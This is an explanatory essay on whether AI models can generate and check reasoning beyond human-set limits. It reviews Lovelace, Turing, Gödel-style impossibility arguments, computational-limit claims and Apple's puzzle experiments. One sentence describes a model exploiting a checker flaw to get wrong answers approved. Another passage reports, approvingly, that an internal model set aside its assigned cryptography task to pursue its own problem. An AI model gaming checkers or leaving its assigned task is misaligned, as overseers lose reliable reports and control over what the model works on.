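# Whether AI can generate and check reasoning beyond human-defined limits

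## The claim and what would count against it

A language model is a neural network that produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Many of the newest are reasoning models, which are trained to write out their reasoning at length before they answer. Much of that training is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, receives a score (the reward) and becomes more likely to repeat the outputs that scored well. Reasoning models now write programs, scientific arguments and mathematical proofs, and people disagree about how far their reasoning can go beyond what humans put into them.

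One camp holds that an AI system is only ever a tool that works within human-defined constraints, meaning anything people fix in advance, such as its training data, its reward or the problem. On this view, a model cannot reliably produce reasoning that goes beyond those constraints, and could not reliably confirm such reasoning if it produced some by chance. The other camp cites as counterevidence research on models that criticise their own answers, models trained as verifiers (programs or models that judge whether a proposed answer or proof is correct), and AI proofs checked by a computer.

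The first camp's strongest argument is that people wrote the text the model learned from, chose what earned a reward and posed the question. On this view, output that looks new is recombined old material, and if it is also right, that is because a person, or a program that a person wrote, threw away the wrong outputs. The computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati holds a practical version of that last point, that models should propose and outside checkers should decide. A single clear counterexample would refute the claim that models cannot generate and check reasoning beyond human-defined limits, while the milder claim that they often get such reasoning wrong could still be true however many times they succeeded.

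### Lovelace's remark and Turing's replies

The idea is older than electronic computers. In 1843 Ada Lovelace published a translation of an article about the Analytical Engine, a mechanical general-purpose computer that Charles Babbage had designed but never built. She added her own notes, which were three times as long as the article. In the last, Note G, she wrote that the engine had "no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and could do "whatever we know how to order it to perform". She thought it could follow analysis but could not anticipate new truths. She meant this as a caution against exaggerated hopes for a new machine.

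Lovelace did not think the machine would be less reliable than people. Rather the reverse. In Note F she compared published tables of the moon's motion, in which several astronomers had worked out about 295 coefficients by hand. Fourteen differed even in sign, and only 101 of the rest agreed exactly. The engine, she thought, would do away with the commonest source of such errors. So the modern claim joins two ideas that she kept apart, that machines originate nothing and that nobody can trust their results. (Her own notes do show the limits of obedience. The table of operations for computing the Bernoulli numbers, printed with Note G, has one division upside down, and an engine that followed it faithfully would have produced wrong numbers.)

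The mathematician Alan Turing gave several replies to Ada Lovelace in 1950, one of which concerned her evidence. The Analytical Engine gave her no reason to believe that machines could originate anything, but that does not show that no machine could. The engine was also a universal computer, so with enough storage and speed and the right program, it could have imitated any other digital machine, including one that originates things, if such a machine is possible.

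Turing then took up the complaint that a machine can never do anything really new. He asked who could be sure that their own original work had not grown from a seed planted by a teacher, or from well-known general principles. He thought a better form of the complaint was that machines can never take us by surprise, and replied that they often surprised him, usually because he had calculated carelessly or not at all. That reply is weak on its own, since dice surprise people too, but the point behind it is much better. Turing wrote that philosophers and mathematicians tend to assume that once a mind has a fact, it also has all the fact's consequences. This assumption is false, so we can learn something new by working out the consequences of what we already know. Every theorem in mathematics, for example, is a consequence of axioms that somebody already had.

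His last reply was that machines can learn. He proposed building a program like a child's mind and educating it, partly with rewards and punishments, and he predicted that the teacher would often be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside". This fairly describes how developers now train language models. They write the learning procedure but not the rules the model ends up with. Lovelace's phrase about what "we know how to order" fits such a machine badly. But Turing's teacher still chooses the lessons and the rewards, and present-day versions of the claim now rest on that.

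### Two current versions

Ken Archer, a philosopher who works on responsible AI at Microsoft, and Harald Wiltsche, a philosopher of science at Linköping University in Sweden, base their argument on Edmund Husserl's phenomenology, his study of how things appear in experience. Microsoft's *Extending Human Intelligence Through AI* explains the theory that people perceive stable things through change. For example, a cup stays the same cup while someone walks around it. Words such as "red" or "larger than" turn those stable structures into concepts, which accumulate in language over time. A language model learns the statistical relations among the words, so it can extend patterns that human experience has already laid down, but it has no experience of its own to correct it. Archer and Wiltsche think this explains both why models are fluent and why they fluently assert false things.

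They draw two conclusions from this. The first is that models do well on familiar patterns of reasoning but fail when a task asks them to combine concepts in new ways, and that this is a structural limit better engineering will not remove. The second is that trustworthy behaviour comes from the people who build a system and check its outputs, and that their responsibility "cannot be delegated to or shared with models".

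Experiments can bear on the first conclusion but hardly on the second, which is a view about who must answer for a result. An engineer who signs off a bridge is responsible for it however good the software was, so the signature is no evidence that the software was bad. Archer and Wiltsche, in *AI is Not Artificial*, also infer that because AI presupposes human intelligence, it is not beyond human understanding or control. That inference seems too quick, because the origin of an ability does not settle how far it goes, and Turing's remark about seeds and teachers applies to human thinkers as well. The crux is correction by the world, which Archer and Wiltsche say people have and models lack. But when a model runs its own program and the program crashes, the model receives something other than more human text. Whether that kind of correction is enough is an empirical question.

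The other, blunter version of the claim appears in *AI Ascends*, a Newsmax article that Mind Matters reprinted in May 2025. Mind Matters is a news site of the Walter Bradley Center for Natural and Artificial Intelligence, which defends the idea that human minds are exceptional. According to the article, language models retrieve and organise knowledge but neither understand nor create, and AI "merely recombines" known ideas. The article argues that AI can search a finite space of solutions by brute force, but that the creative act is narrowing that space, which only people do.

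The article is useful because it commits to two tests. One is mathematical: it calls solving long-open problems, "like the Riemann Hypothesis", a "true, inarguable benchmark of creativity", and adds that no AI had "independently" solved any major open problem. In *A New Age of Mathematics Has Arrived*, the science writer Ball (2026) recounts that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, has since proved the Riemann Hypothesis with the company's model Claude. On that account, any dispute now has to be about the word "independently".

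The other is the Lovelace Test, which the article treats as the final test an AI must pass before anyone may claim that machines are creative. Bringsjord, Bello and Ferrucci (2001), in *Creativity, the Turing Test, and the (Better) Lovelace Test*, proposed it as a replacement for Turing's conversation test, which they thought rewarded trickery. Roughly, a system passes when its designer cannot explain how it produced its output. In *AI Ascends*, the output must lie beyond the "intent or explanation" of the programmers. By October, Mind Matters (2025) was using a looser wording, which requires only that the programmer did not intend or foresee the output.

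These wordings lead to different verdicts. Almost any language model would seem to pass under the 2001 wording, because developers cannot trace how a large neural network arrived at a particular sentence. In an interview, Mind Matters' *Thinking Machines?* (2020), Selmer Bringsjord granted that such systems are black boxes but denied that this was enough to pass. He did not count AlphaGo, the program that beat a world champion at the board game Go with a move contrary to all convention, because Go is a well-defined game and people know that an algorithm for playing it perfectly exists. He wanted a task with no known algorithm, and said that a novel "of the right sort" would get his attention, provided that nobody had stored the passages in advance.

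That extra condition makes the article's two tests conflict. Mathematicians can write a conjecture in a formal system, a fixed set of axioms and rules of inference in which a computer can check every proof step. A simple program could then list all possible proofs, shortest first, and check each one. This would take impractically long for any interesting theorem, but it is an algorithm, and it will find a proof if one exists. Bringsjord's reason for dismissing Go therefore seems to apply to theorem-proving too, which the article calls inarguable. According to R&D World, the AI researcher Mark Riedl had complained years earlier that the original test has no clear or measurable parameters. He proposed a version in which an evaluator sets definite requirements for the thing to be created and need not judge whether it is surprising.

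### Finding an answer and checking it

The claim is easier to measure as three questions: whether a model can generate reasoning that its makers did not supply, whether it can validate that reasoning, and how often its checks are correct. The first two questions are separate because finding an answer and checking one are different tasks.

A map of Australia's six states and the Northern Territory can be coloured with three colours so that no two regions with a common land border match. The seven regions can be coloured in 3⁷ = 2,187 ways, but only 18 obey this rule, so random colouring would succeed about once in 120 tries. Checking a finished map takes nine comparisons, one for each land border. With 50 regions there are about 7 × 10²³ colourings, but a flat map has at most 144 pairs of neighbours to compare. A clever solver avoids most of the search, but nobody knows a method that is quick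 on every map.

A program that compares all nine pairs is a sound verifier, which means that it never accepts a wrong answer. A verifier's false positive rate is the share of wrong answers it accepts, and its false negative rate is the share of right answers it rejects. Suppose a program skips the border between New South Wales and Victoria. It will accept all 18 right colourings and 18 of the 2,169 wrong ones. Its false positive rate is only 0.8%, but if the colourings come from random guessing, half of those it approves will be wrong on average. If the program instead checks all nine borders and treats the sea between Victoria and Tasmania as a tenth, it will accept no wrong colourings but reject 6 of the 18 right ones, a false negative rate of one third.

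The reliability of a verifier-approved answer depends on both the verifier's error rates and how often the solver is right. Approved answers are least reliable on hard problems, where right answers are rare.

A colouring of one map can be checked border by border, but the statement that four colours are enough for any flat map covers infinitely many maps. Somebody has to find a proof of it, which a checker can then follow step by step. Research plans and historical arguments have no exact check, so the verifier has to use judgement.

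### Five kinds of constraint

"Beyond human-defined limits" is also too vague to test until someone says which limit. People set at least five limits on an AI system, and a system can exceed one while staying well within another.

| Constraint | What people fix | What going past it would look like |
|---|---|---|
| Data | The text and examples the model learns from | Correct reasoning that the examples neither contain nor closely resemble |
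| Reward | The score that training pushes up | Good work by a standard that the score did not measure |
| Problem | The question | A question of the system's own that turns out to be worth answering |
| Rules of inference | The steps that count as valid | A new axiom or method of argument that proves sound |
| Checker | The program or person that accepts or rejects | A correct verdict where the checker is wrong or has none to give |

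AlphaGo's unconventional move went beyond what human players would have taught it, but the program was still playing to win under the rules of Go. Similarly, a model that proves an open conjecture in a formal system may use ideas found in no human text, although people supplied the conjecture, the axioms and the checker.

The fact that the rules of inference stay fixed should matter less than it may appear to. Human mathematicians mostly work within fixed rules too, and nobody calls them tools because of it. Turing noticed that at each point in a proof the rules permit a very large number of next steps, and that the choice among them makes "the difference between a brilliant and a footling reasoner". Following the rules guarantees only that the reasoning is valid.

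Sceptics now most often fall back on the problem constraint. In *On creativity, the Riemann hypothesis, powers of two and the death machine*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) describes a fellow researcher who argued, less than a week after news of the Riemann proof, that AI cannot be truly creative because no AI has come up with a question as good as Riemann's. Häggström replies that current systems fail this standard almost by definition, because a mathematical question takes years to acquire that sort of prestige and the best models have done independent research-level mathematics for less than one. He is right about the timing, but the researcher could fall back on a more modest test, such as whether mathematicians choose to work on questions that a model has posed. Ball argues, along similar lines but more carefully, that proofs are only part of mathematics and that humans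 have to interpret them and explain why they matter. If he is right, this limits what a proof achieves but leaves open whether a machine can find one.

A model can get past its reward and checker in a bad way, by exploiting a flaw in the checker to get a wrong answer approved. Because its makers did not intend or foresee this, the model would pass the loosest wording of the Lovelace Test.

### Observations that would count

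The strongest evidence against the claim that models cannot generate new reasoning would be a correct solution to a problem that was still open when the model's training data ended, because the model would have had no answer to copy. Exam scores are much weaker evidence, since the questions, or similar ones, may be in the data. Even when a model solves an open problem, the decisive idea may have come from a person or a neglected paper. The Mind Matters objection about narrowing the search is sensible to check here, and anyone with a record of the work can do so by seeing whether the person or the model chose the approach.

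Testing validation requires a different experiment, in which a researcher gives a model a mixture of right and wrong answers, withholds outside feedback, asks for verdicts and compares them with those of a sound verifier. It would count against the claim if the model told right answers from wrong ones clearly better than chance, and if its revisions increased the number of right answers. An AI proof that a separate program has checked is strong evidence about generation but very little evidence about validation, because the program did the validating. People on both sides of the argument conflate generation and validation.

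Reliability depends on how often a model accepts wrong answers, how often it rejects right ones, and how both rates change as problems get harder. Nobody has an answer key for problems that no person can solve, so researchers have to measure a model's judgement where exact checks exist, or wait until someone settles the question, and then assume that the rates carry over to the cases they care about. Defenders of the claim seldom say what error rate would satisfy them. Human referees pass wrong proofs and reject right ones, so the fair comparison is with expert reviewers judging the same answers. A model that matched them would be about as reliable as the people who now do the checking.

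## Theoretical arguments for a fixed limit

Some defenders of the claim think mathematical arguments can replace the slow work of measuring error rates. They argue that an AI system cannot check itself, or cannot do everything a person can, however well its makers build and train it. If such an argument held for real systems, no experiment could overturn it. Most of the theorems behind these arguments are correct. The problem is usually in treating a working language model as the mathematical object the theorem describes.

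### Gödel's theorems and self-checking

In 1931 the logician Kurt Gödel proved two theorems that limit formal systems. They hold for any system T that is consistent (it never proves both a statement and its negation), can express the arithmetic of whole numbers, and has axioms that an algorithm could list. Gödel coded statements and proofs as numbers, so that claims about proofs in T became claims about arithmetic. He then wrote a sentence G that amounts to "G has no proof in T". If T proved G, it would also prove that G has a proof, which contradicts G. So a consistent T cannot prove G, and G is therefore true. Adding G to the axioms creates a larger system with an unprovable sentence of its own.

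Gödel could also write "T is consistent" as a sentence of arithmetic. The argument just given shows that if T is consistent, then G is true, and it is simple enough to carry out inside T. If T could prove its own consistency, it could therefore also prove G, which a consistent T cannot do. So no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency, which is the second incompleteness theorem. In 1955 Martin Löb showed that T can prove "if T proves X, then X is true" only when T already proves X, so T has no general way to prove that what it proves is true.

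People who apply Gödel's incompleteness theorems to AI reason that a computer program follows fixed rules, so its reasoning amounts to a formal system, and such a system cannot prove itself consistent. They conclude that an AI cannot validate its own reasoning and that something outside it must. The security vendor Pentera, for example, argues from the second theorem that "self-attestation is not validation", although it grants that the first theorem rules out nothing people do with AI today.

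Gödel's theorem shows that T cannot prove its own consistency if T is consistent. But someone who doubted T would learn nothing from such a proof, because in an inconsistent system every statement has a proof, including the statement that the system is consistent.

Checking a single proof doesn't require a proof that arithmetic is consistent, because each step only has to be an axiom or follow from earlier steps by a rule. For example, two axioms for addition are x + 0 = x and x + (y + 1) = (x + y) + 1. From them, 2 + 2 = (2 + 1) + 1 = ((2 + 0) + 1) + 1 = (2 + 1) + 1, which is 4 by the definition of the numbers. A checker can compare each step with the axioms whether or not arithmetic as a whole is consistent. Gödel's own argument depends on proof checking being mechanical, because otherwise he could not have turned "this is a proof of that" into arithmetic.

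If arithmetic turned out to be inconsistent, checked proofs would lose their value, but this would affect human mathematicians just as much. Mathematicians can prove arithmetic consistent within set theory, a stronger system, and they trust set theory because long use has turned up no contradiction. A language model can write the same proof and rely on the same experience.

A language model is also not much like T, because it contradicts itself and can withdraw a claim after finding a mistake in it. Gödel's theorems concern systems that never contradict themselves. They have no bearing on how often a language model catches its mistakes, which is the important question for a reasoner of this kind.

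Pentera draws a similar conclusion from Alfred Tarski's theorem that a sufficiently rich language cannot define truth for all its own sentences. It infers that a model cannot internally separate true statements from likely ones. But Tarski ruled out only a single definition that covers every sentence. A pocket calculator correctly computes 17 × 23 = 391 without such a definition, and the theorem does not prevent a model from learning to do the same.

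The philosopher J. R. Lucas used Gödel's work to argue that people are not machines, in a paper he presented in Oxford in 1959. Suppose that a machine were a complete model of a mathematician. The statements it could prove would form a system T with its own sentence G. The machine could not prove G, but the mathematician could follow Gödel's argument and see that G is true, so the mathematician is not that machine. Roger Penrose revived the argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989). If the argument were sound, machines would be limited by their rules in a way that people are not.

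It goes wrong at the word "see". Gödel's argument establishes "if T is consistent, then G", and T has a proof of that too, so up to this point the machine and the mathematician are level. To go further, the mathematician has to know that T is consistent. But T is supposed to contain everything the mathematician can prove, so this would mean knowing that one's own reasoning has no contradiction anywhere in it. People cannot prove that about themselves. (The philosopher C. H. Whitely answered Lucas in 1962 with a sentence along the lines of "Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence", which everyone except Lucas can assert without difficulty.)

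### Accuracy and trust

A more careful argument of this family dates from 2025. Panigrahy and Sharan, in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-Level Reasoning*, do not try to show that people surpass every possible AI. They prove that no system can have three particular properties at once, and a lot depends on how they define them:

- A system is accurate if it never gives a wrong answer. It may reply "don't know" whenever it likes.
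- A group of people trusts the system if they assume that it is accurate. The assumption may rest on proof, on experience or on a mistake.
- A system reasons at human level if, whenever a person has a provably correct solution to a problem, the system has at least some chance of solving that problem too.

One of Panigrahy and Sharan's test problems is to decide whether a given computer program always halts, meaning that it finishes on every input. For an AI system A, they write a program, the Gödel program, that takes as input another program P and a record of A working on P. It first checks that every step in the record is one A could have taken. If the record passes this check and ends with the verdict that P always halts, the Gödel program runs P on this same input and then outputs something different from what P did. Otherwise, it stops at once.

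The Gödel program could run forever only while running P, and it runs P only after A has certified that P halts, so the Gödel program always halts if A is accurate. But A can never certify this. If it did, someone could give the Gödel program its own code and the record of that certification as input. The program would then run itself on the same input and output something different from its own output, which is impossible. So people who trust A have a short proof that the Gödel program halts, even though A can only output "don't know".

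The proof is correct, but the people's advantage comes entirely from assuming that A is accurate. A can prove the conditional "if A is accurate, the Gödel program always halts", but it cannot assert the conclusion. A second AI that assumed A's accuracy could assert the conclusion as easily as a person could. So the theorem distinguishes a system from its observers, whether they are human or AI.

The definitions also exclude nearly everything people would call accurate or human-level in practice. A system that gives one wrong answer in a billion is not accurate by these definitions, so no present language model qualifies, and neither does any mathematician. A system that solved every problem anyone had ever posed, except this one program written about itself, would not count as reasoning at human level. Panigrahy and Sharan acknowledge that their results concern the worst case and that such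 a system could still solve a vast number of interesting problems.

One version of their result relaxes the demand for perfection and requires only that the system be calibrated. If it says a program halts with some probability, the true probability must be within 0.25 of that figure. Even then, they construct a program that provably halts with probability at least 0.99 but on which the system always has to abstain. They also note that retraining A to handle its Gödel program produces a new system with a new Gödel program. The gap is therefore permanent, but it involves a question that someone has to design around the particular system.

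### Errors on infinitely many questions

Hallucination usually means presenting something false or baseless as fact. Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024) use a broader definition in *Hallucination is Inevitable*. They suppose that a function f assigns one correct answer to every possible input, and they count any departure from f as hallucination. They then prove that for every language model there is some computable f that the model fails to reproduce, however many examples of f it has trained on.

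Their proof is a diagonal argument, the kind of construction that also drives Gödel's. List all the models at every stage of their training, and list all the questions. Then choose the correct answer to question 1 so that it differs from what model 1 answers, the correct answer to question 2 so that it differs from what model 2 answers, and so on. With three models and three yes-or-no questions, the result might look like this:

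| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | yes | no | yes |
| Model 2 | no | no | yes |
| Model 3 | yes | yes | yes |
| Correct answer | no | yes | no |

Every model is wrong at least once, because the last row contradicts the diagonal. A slightly more elaborate choice makes every model wrong on infinitely many questions. Xu and colleagues add the corollary that no model can prevent itself from hallucinating by writing out its reasoning or by any other method that relies on the model alone.

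This construction defines the correct answers to differ from the models' answers. The answer to a real question, such as whether a bridge will hold, does not depend on what a model predicts. The construction applies to any computable procedure, including spreadsheets and chess programs, and would apply to people if what brains do is computable. But it covers only systems that learn about f from examples. Xu and colleagues exempt models that can consult a database or run a calculator, since these get information about f in another way.

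A model can err on infinitely many inputs and still rarely err in use, because those inputs can be rare. Similarly, if a coin is tossed until it lands heads, the number of tosses could be any of the infinitely many whole numbers above 20, but it will exceed 20 only about once in a million tries. Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025) apply this reasoning to language models in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*. They accept that every model errs on infinitely many inputs, but prove that enough good training data can make the probability of meeting one of those inputs arbitrarily small. They conclude that if a model hallucinates often in practice, the cause is its data or algorithm rather than the limit established by a diagonal argument.

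That answers Xu and colleagues, but it gives little support to the idea that machines can reason beyond their data. The proof uses a program called Rote Memorizer, which stores every question and answer in its training data and returns a blank for any other question. It succeeds because the training answers are all correct and because the training data include almost every question short enough to be likely. With an alphabet of 26 letters and a space, there are about 4 × 10²⁸ possible strings of 20 characters. Suzuki and colleagues show that such huge quantities of data are unavoidable if one assumes nothing about how the correct answers are related, and they do not suggest that real models learn this way. Real models can do better only by exploiting regularities in the answers, and how much this helps has to be tested by experiment.

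### Computing time

Another argument, published by Sikka and Sikka in July 2025 in *Hallucination Stations On Some Basic Limitations of Transformer-Based Language Models*, is based on the amount of computation a model performs. Current language models use a design called the transformer, which compares each token in a text with the others. The model represents each token as a list of d numbers, so a text of N tokens takes roughly N²·d operations, whatever task the text describes. Sikka and Sikka report that in their set-up, a small Llama model performs 109,243,372,873 operations for any input of 17 tokens.

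The Sikkas argue that no model can correctly carry out a task that needs more steps than this. According to their theorem, if a prompt of N tokens contains a task of size n, with n smaller than N, and the task takes on the order of n³ steps or more, then the model "will unavoidably hallucinate". They extend this to agents, systems that let a model take actions such as running code. As a corollary, they argue that a model cannot check somebody else's answer to such a task, because a reliable check would generally take just as long.

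However, the Sikkas' operation count covers only one pass through the network, which produces one token. A model that writes out 10,000 tokens of working makes 10,000 passes, and each pass can use the tokens already written. In the Llama example, each token takes about 6.4 billion operations, so 10,000 tokens take at least 64 trillion, nearly 600 times the original figure.

A model that has to answer immediately does face a real limit. The survey *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) notes that essentially all known results place such transformers inside a class called TC⁰, which contains only problems that circuits with a fixed number of layers can solve. William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal studied what writing out intermediate steps adds in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023). As *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026) summarises their result, transformers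 whose number of intermediate steps grows polynomially with the length of the input can solve exactly the problems in P, the class of problems that ordinary computers can solve in polynomial time. This includes every problem that can be solved in n³ steps. With no limit on the number of intermediate steps, a transformer can imitate any Turing machine, and hence any computer program.

These results show what a suitably constructed transformer could do, but not whether training would ever produce one. However, the Sikkas claim a limit on all transformers, so a single exception would refute that claim. They considered reasoning models and gave two reasons for thinking that the extra reasoning steps would not help. The first is that each pass still has the same low complexity, but a computer processor also does a tiny, fixed amount of work per instruction and can still run long programs. The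 second reason is better. Developers allow a model far fewer tokens than many tasks would need, which is a real constraint, although it depends on the token budget and not on any theorem.

One of the Sikkas' examples for the theorem also conflicts with their own formula. The example is multiplying two matrices, or square tables of numbers, with n rows each, which takes n³ multiplications by the textbook method. The prompt has to contain both matrices, which is 2n² numbers, so N is at least 2n² and N² is at least 4n⁴. For two matrices with 100 rows, the textbook method takes a million multiplications. The prompt is at least 20,000 tokens long, so the formula gives the model at least 400 million operations, even before multiplying by d.

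The Sikkas' proof also treats the running time of a familiar algorithm as the difficulty of matrix multiplication itself. It cites the time hierarchy theorem, published by Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns in 1965, which shows that computers given sufficiently more time can always solve some problems that they cannot solve with less. But the theorem's proof constructs such problems specially, and it does not establish whether matrix multiplication is one of them.

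In 1969, Volker Strassen showed that the standard method of multiplying matrices uses more multiplications than necessary. He found a way to multiply two 2×2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. A larger matrix can be split into four blocks, so the same method applies to the blocks, then to the blocks within them, and so on. For 1,024×1,024 matrices, the splitting goes ten levels deep, and the number of multiplications falls from 8¹⁰ (about 1.07 billion) to 7¹⁰ (about 282 million). For n×n matrices, the count grows as n to the power 2.81, and later methods have brought the exponent below 2.372.

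Another of the Sikkas' examples is the Floyd–Warshall algorithm, which finds the shortest route between every pair of n points in a network in n³ steps. Here many computer scientists did believe that no method could be substantially faster. They called this the APSP hypothesis and used it to argue that many other problems were hard too. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, October 2026) refuted the hypothesis with an algorithm that takes on the order of n^2.9995 steps when the distances are whole numbers of reasonable size. The paper also refuted a companion hypothesis about 3SUM, the problem of deciding whether any three of n given numbers add up to zero, by lowering the exponent from 2 to 1.9992.

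An internal version of Claude discovered the core of this result. An Anthropic employee had asked it to verify and improve some cryptographic constructions, but it instead developed the new algorithm in a session of 16 million output tokens with no human input. Alman and Vassilevska Williams then simplified and extended the result, and another internal model later certified the main theorems in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof.

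The method starts from known reductions, which turn both shortest paths and 3SUM into the problem of computing selected entries in the product of two long, thin matrices. The existing options were to compute each selected entry separately or to compute the entire product. The new algorithm uses a recursive method that Don Coppersmith published in 1982, similar in spirit to Strassen's, and skips every branch of the recursion that contributes only to unselected entries. The hard part is showing that few branches remain. Alman and Vassilevska Williams mention that they had tried approaches of this kind with other algebraic identities, without success.

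This is strong evidence that a model can generate reasoning its makers did not supply, and the model even departed from the problem it was given. The objection that it recombined human material applies here too, but it applies equally to most papers in the field. The result matters here because n³ had looked like a lower limit, but it has no practical benefit. For a network of a million points, the lower exponent would save less than one per cent, and the algorithm's hidden constant factors are enormous.

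Within weeks, other papers disproved more of these conjectured lower bounds. Chan, Itakura and colleagues (2026), in *3SUM Made Simpler (Without Matrix Multiplication)*, found a different fast algorithm for 3SUM and disproved a conjecture about sums with a larger odd number of terms. Fischer (2026), in *The Hyperclique Hypothesis is False*, refuted another conjectured lower bound with a proof he describes as "almost entirely due to AI".

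The corollary about checking has a separate problem, which is that checking an answer can take much less computation than finding it, as with the coloured maps. In the 1970s Rūsiņš Freivalds found a quick test for matrix products. Suppose someone claims that C is the product of two 1,000 × 1,000 matrices, A and B. Recomputing it by the textbook method takes a billion multiplications. The test picks a random column r of a thousand zeros and ones and compares A × (B × r) with C × r, which takes three million. If C is wrong, the two results differ at least half the time. Twenty rounds take 60 million multiplications and miss an error less than once in a million tries. Alman and Vassilevska Williams note that a checker of shortest paths likewise needs only about n² steps if it receives a suitable proof and may use random numbers.

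The Sikkas' main example for checking is the travelling salesman problem, a good choice because nobody knows a quick general way to confirm that a round trip through n cities is the shortest possible. For 20 cities there are 19!/2, or about 6 × 10¹⁶, possible tours. The Sikkas argue that a checker without approximations or shortcuts would have to compare the proposed tour with all of them. At a hundred million tours per second, this would take about 19 years.

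The Held–Karp algorithm, an exact method from 1962, can find the best tour in seconds because it discards partial routes that can never be part of it. For example, of all the routes that start in Paris, pass through Lyon and Nice in either order, and end in Turin, the algorithm keeps only the shortest, since the others can't improve the tour whatever the rest of it looks like. *Traveling Salesman Problem on Graphs with Proportional Independent Set* (Fang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) explains that the method stores the shortest path for each set of visited cities and each end point, and that its running time grows as n²·2ⁿ. For 20 cities this is about 4 × 10⁸ steps, or some four seconds at the same speed. An agent can write this short program, run it on the computer's processor as a person would, and compare the result with the proposed tour.

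The Sikkas are right that the exponential growth does not go away. Miyamoto (2026) reports in *Faster Quantum Algorithms for TSP and More* that nobody has found an algorithm for ordinary computers that replaces the 2 in 2ⁿ with a smaller number for every version of the problem. With 60 cities, Held–Karp would need over a million years at a hundred million steps per second. But everyone who uses the method faces that difficulty, so it gives human checkers no advantage over artificial ones.

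The Sikkas also concede that their work is about individual models, and that several models working together "can obviously achieve higher abilities". This is hard to reconcile with the rest of their argument. If ten copies of a model can divide up a task that is too long for one, then one copy can do the ten shares in turn and keep notes, which is roughly what a reasoning model does.

### Apple's puzzle experiments

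As further support, the Sikkas cite *The Illusion of Thinking*, an Apple study by Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (June 2025) that tested reasoning models on puzzles. The researchers distrusted the usual mathematics benchmarks because models may have seen the questions in training. With puzzles, they could raise the difficulty step by step while keeping the rules the same, and use a simulator to check every move.

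The Apple team used four puzzles. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, without placing a larger disc on a smaller one. In Checker Jumping, red and blue pieces in a row must swap places. In River Crossing, pairs of people must cross in a small boat under rules about who may be left with whom. In Blocks World, the player rearranges stacks of blocks. The team ran five reasoning models, including OpenAI's o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and compared some of them with versions that do not write out long reasoning. They analysed 25 attempts per model at each puzzle size, and allowed the Claude and DeepSeek models up to 64,000 tokens.

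On small puzzles, the ordinary models matched or outperformed the reasoning models and used fewer tokens. On medium-sized puzzles, the reasoning models did better. Beyond a certain size, which varied by model, accuracy fell to zero for both kinds. Close to that size, the reasoning models also began to write less, although most were well below their token limit. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved the Tower of Hanoi almost perfectly with 5 discs, which takes 31 moves, but began to fail at 8 discs, which takes 255. In River Crossing, it failed with just three pairs of people, where a solution takes 11 moves.

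In a variation of the experiment, the Apple team put the solution algorithms for the Tower of Hanoi and Checker Jumping in the prompt, so that the model only had to carry out the steps. Accuracy did not improve, and it collapsed at about the same point as before. Of the team's findings, this is the hardest to reconcile with the expectation that models can check and follow reasoning reliably.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of language models, called Apple's results "pretty devastating". In *A Knockout Blow for LLMs?*, he argues that they confirm his earlier claim that neural networks generalise within the range of their training data and break down outside it. He also raises what he considers the weakness in Apple's argument, that many people fail at 8 discs too. He answers that people invented computers to do long, tedious tasks reliably, so a machine ought to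 do better. That is a fair standard for a product, but the comparison does not show that machines have a limit which people lack.

Within days, *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) objected to the design of the experiment, partly because some answers were too long for the models to write. (One of the comment's authors credits an AI model, Claude Opus, with most of the writing.) Solving the Tower of Hanoi with n discs takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, and the Apple team asked for all of them, which means 1,023 moves for 10 discs and 16,383 for 14. If each move takes five tokens to write, 14 discs need about 82,000 tokens, more than the models' limit. The models were therefore certain to fail on the largest towers, whatever they understood. The objection does not explain the failures at 8 discs, where the full list of moves would fit into about 1,300 tokens.

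A longer answer is also more likely to be ruined by a small error. Suppose a model gets each move right 99.9% of the time, independently of the others. It will then solve 5 discs 97% of the time, 10 discs 36% of the time and 12 discs less than 2% of the time. Plotted against the number of discs, its accuracy seems to collapse suddenly, even though its error rate per move is constant. But again, this explanation does not quite fit the results. Marcus reads Apple's charts as showing that Claude solved 7 discs somewhat less than 80% of the time and 8 discs almost never. A constant error rate that gave 80% at 7 discs would give about 64% at 8. In one comparison, Claude also made more than 100 correct moves with 10 discs but went wrong before move 50 with 12. Something besides accumulated errors therefore went wrong on the larger towers. The models may have detected that the full answer would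 be very long and stopped trying to work it out. The *Comment* argues that the models had some awareness of their own limits, which would also explain why they wrote less as the puzzles grew.

The *Comment* also objects that some of the puzzles were impossible. Apple used a three-person boat for every River Crossing puzzle with more than three pairs. Such a boat can get at most five pairs across under these rules, so a model given six pairs would score zero even if it correctly reported that there was no solution. The results for six or more pairs should be thrown out. Claude's failure with three pairs still counts, because that puzzle can be solved.

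The contrast between 31 correct moves in one puzzle and failure on an 11-move solution in another supports the *Comment*'s third complaint, that the number of moves is a poor measure of difficulty. In the Tower of Hanoi a simple rule determines every move, while River Crossing requires a search through possibilities that mostly fail. The Apple team suggest another explanation, that larger River Crossing puzzles are rare on the web and the models may have seen few of them in training. If so, this is some evidence for the sceptics' view that models depend on familiar patterns.

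The puzzles are not an instance of the Sikkas' theorem. The Sikkas describe the Tower of Hanoi as a problem that inherently takes exponential time, which is true only because the list of moves is exponentially long. Each move takes almost no calculation, and a model that performs billions of operations for every token has far more than enough computing power to find the next move in an 8-disc tower. When it gets the move wrong, the cause must be how it was trained or how it keeps track of its work, and both can differ between models.

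These limits may have changed already. Readers commenting on Marcus's article reported that a chatbot had solved the puzzle with 8 discs, and in one case 9, but this is weak evidence because nobody counted the failures. The models Apple tested date from early 2025, and the session that produced the shortest-paths algorithm in 2026 was 250 times as long as the longest answer Apple allowed. The *Comment* recommends letting models give their solutions in other forms. For the Tower of Hanoi, a model could write a short program that prints the moves for any number of discs, which would show whether it has grasped the method without requiring it to list thousands of moves. Marcus grants that models can sometimes write such code, but adds that "even this is not reliable".

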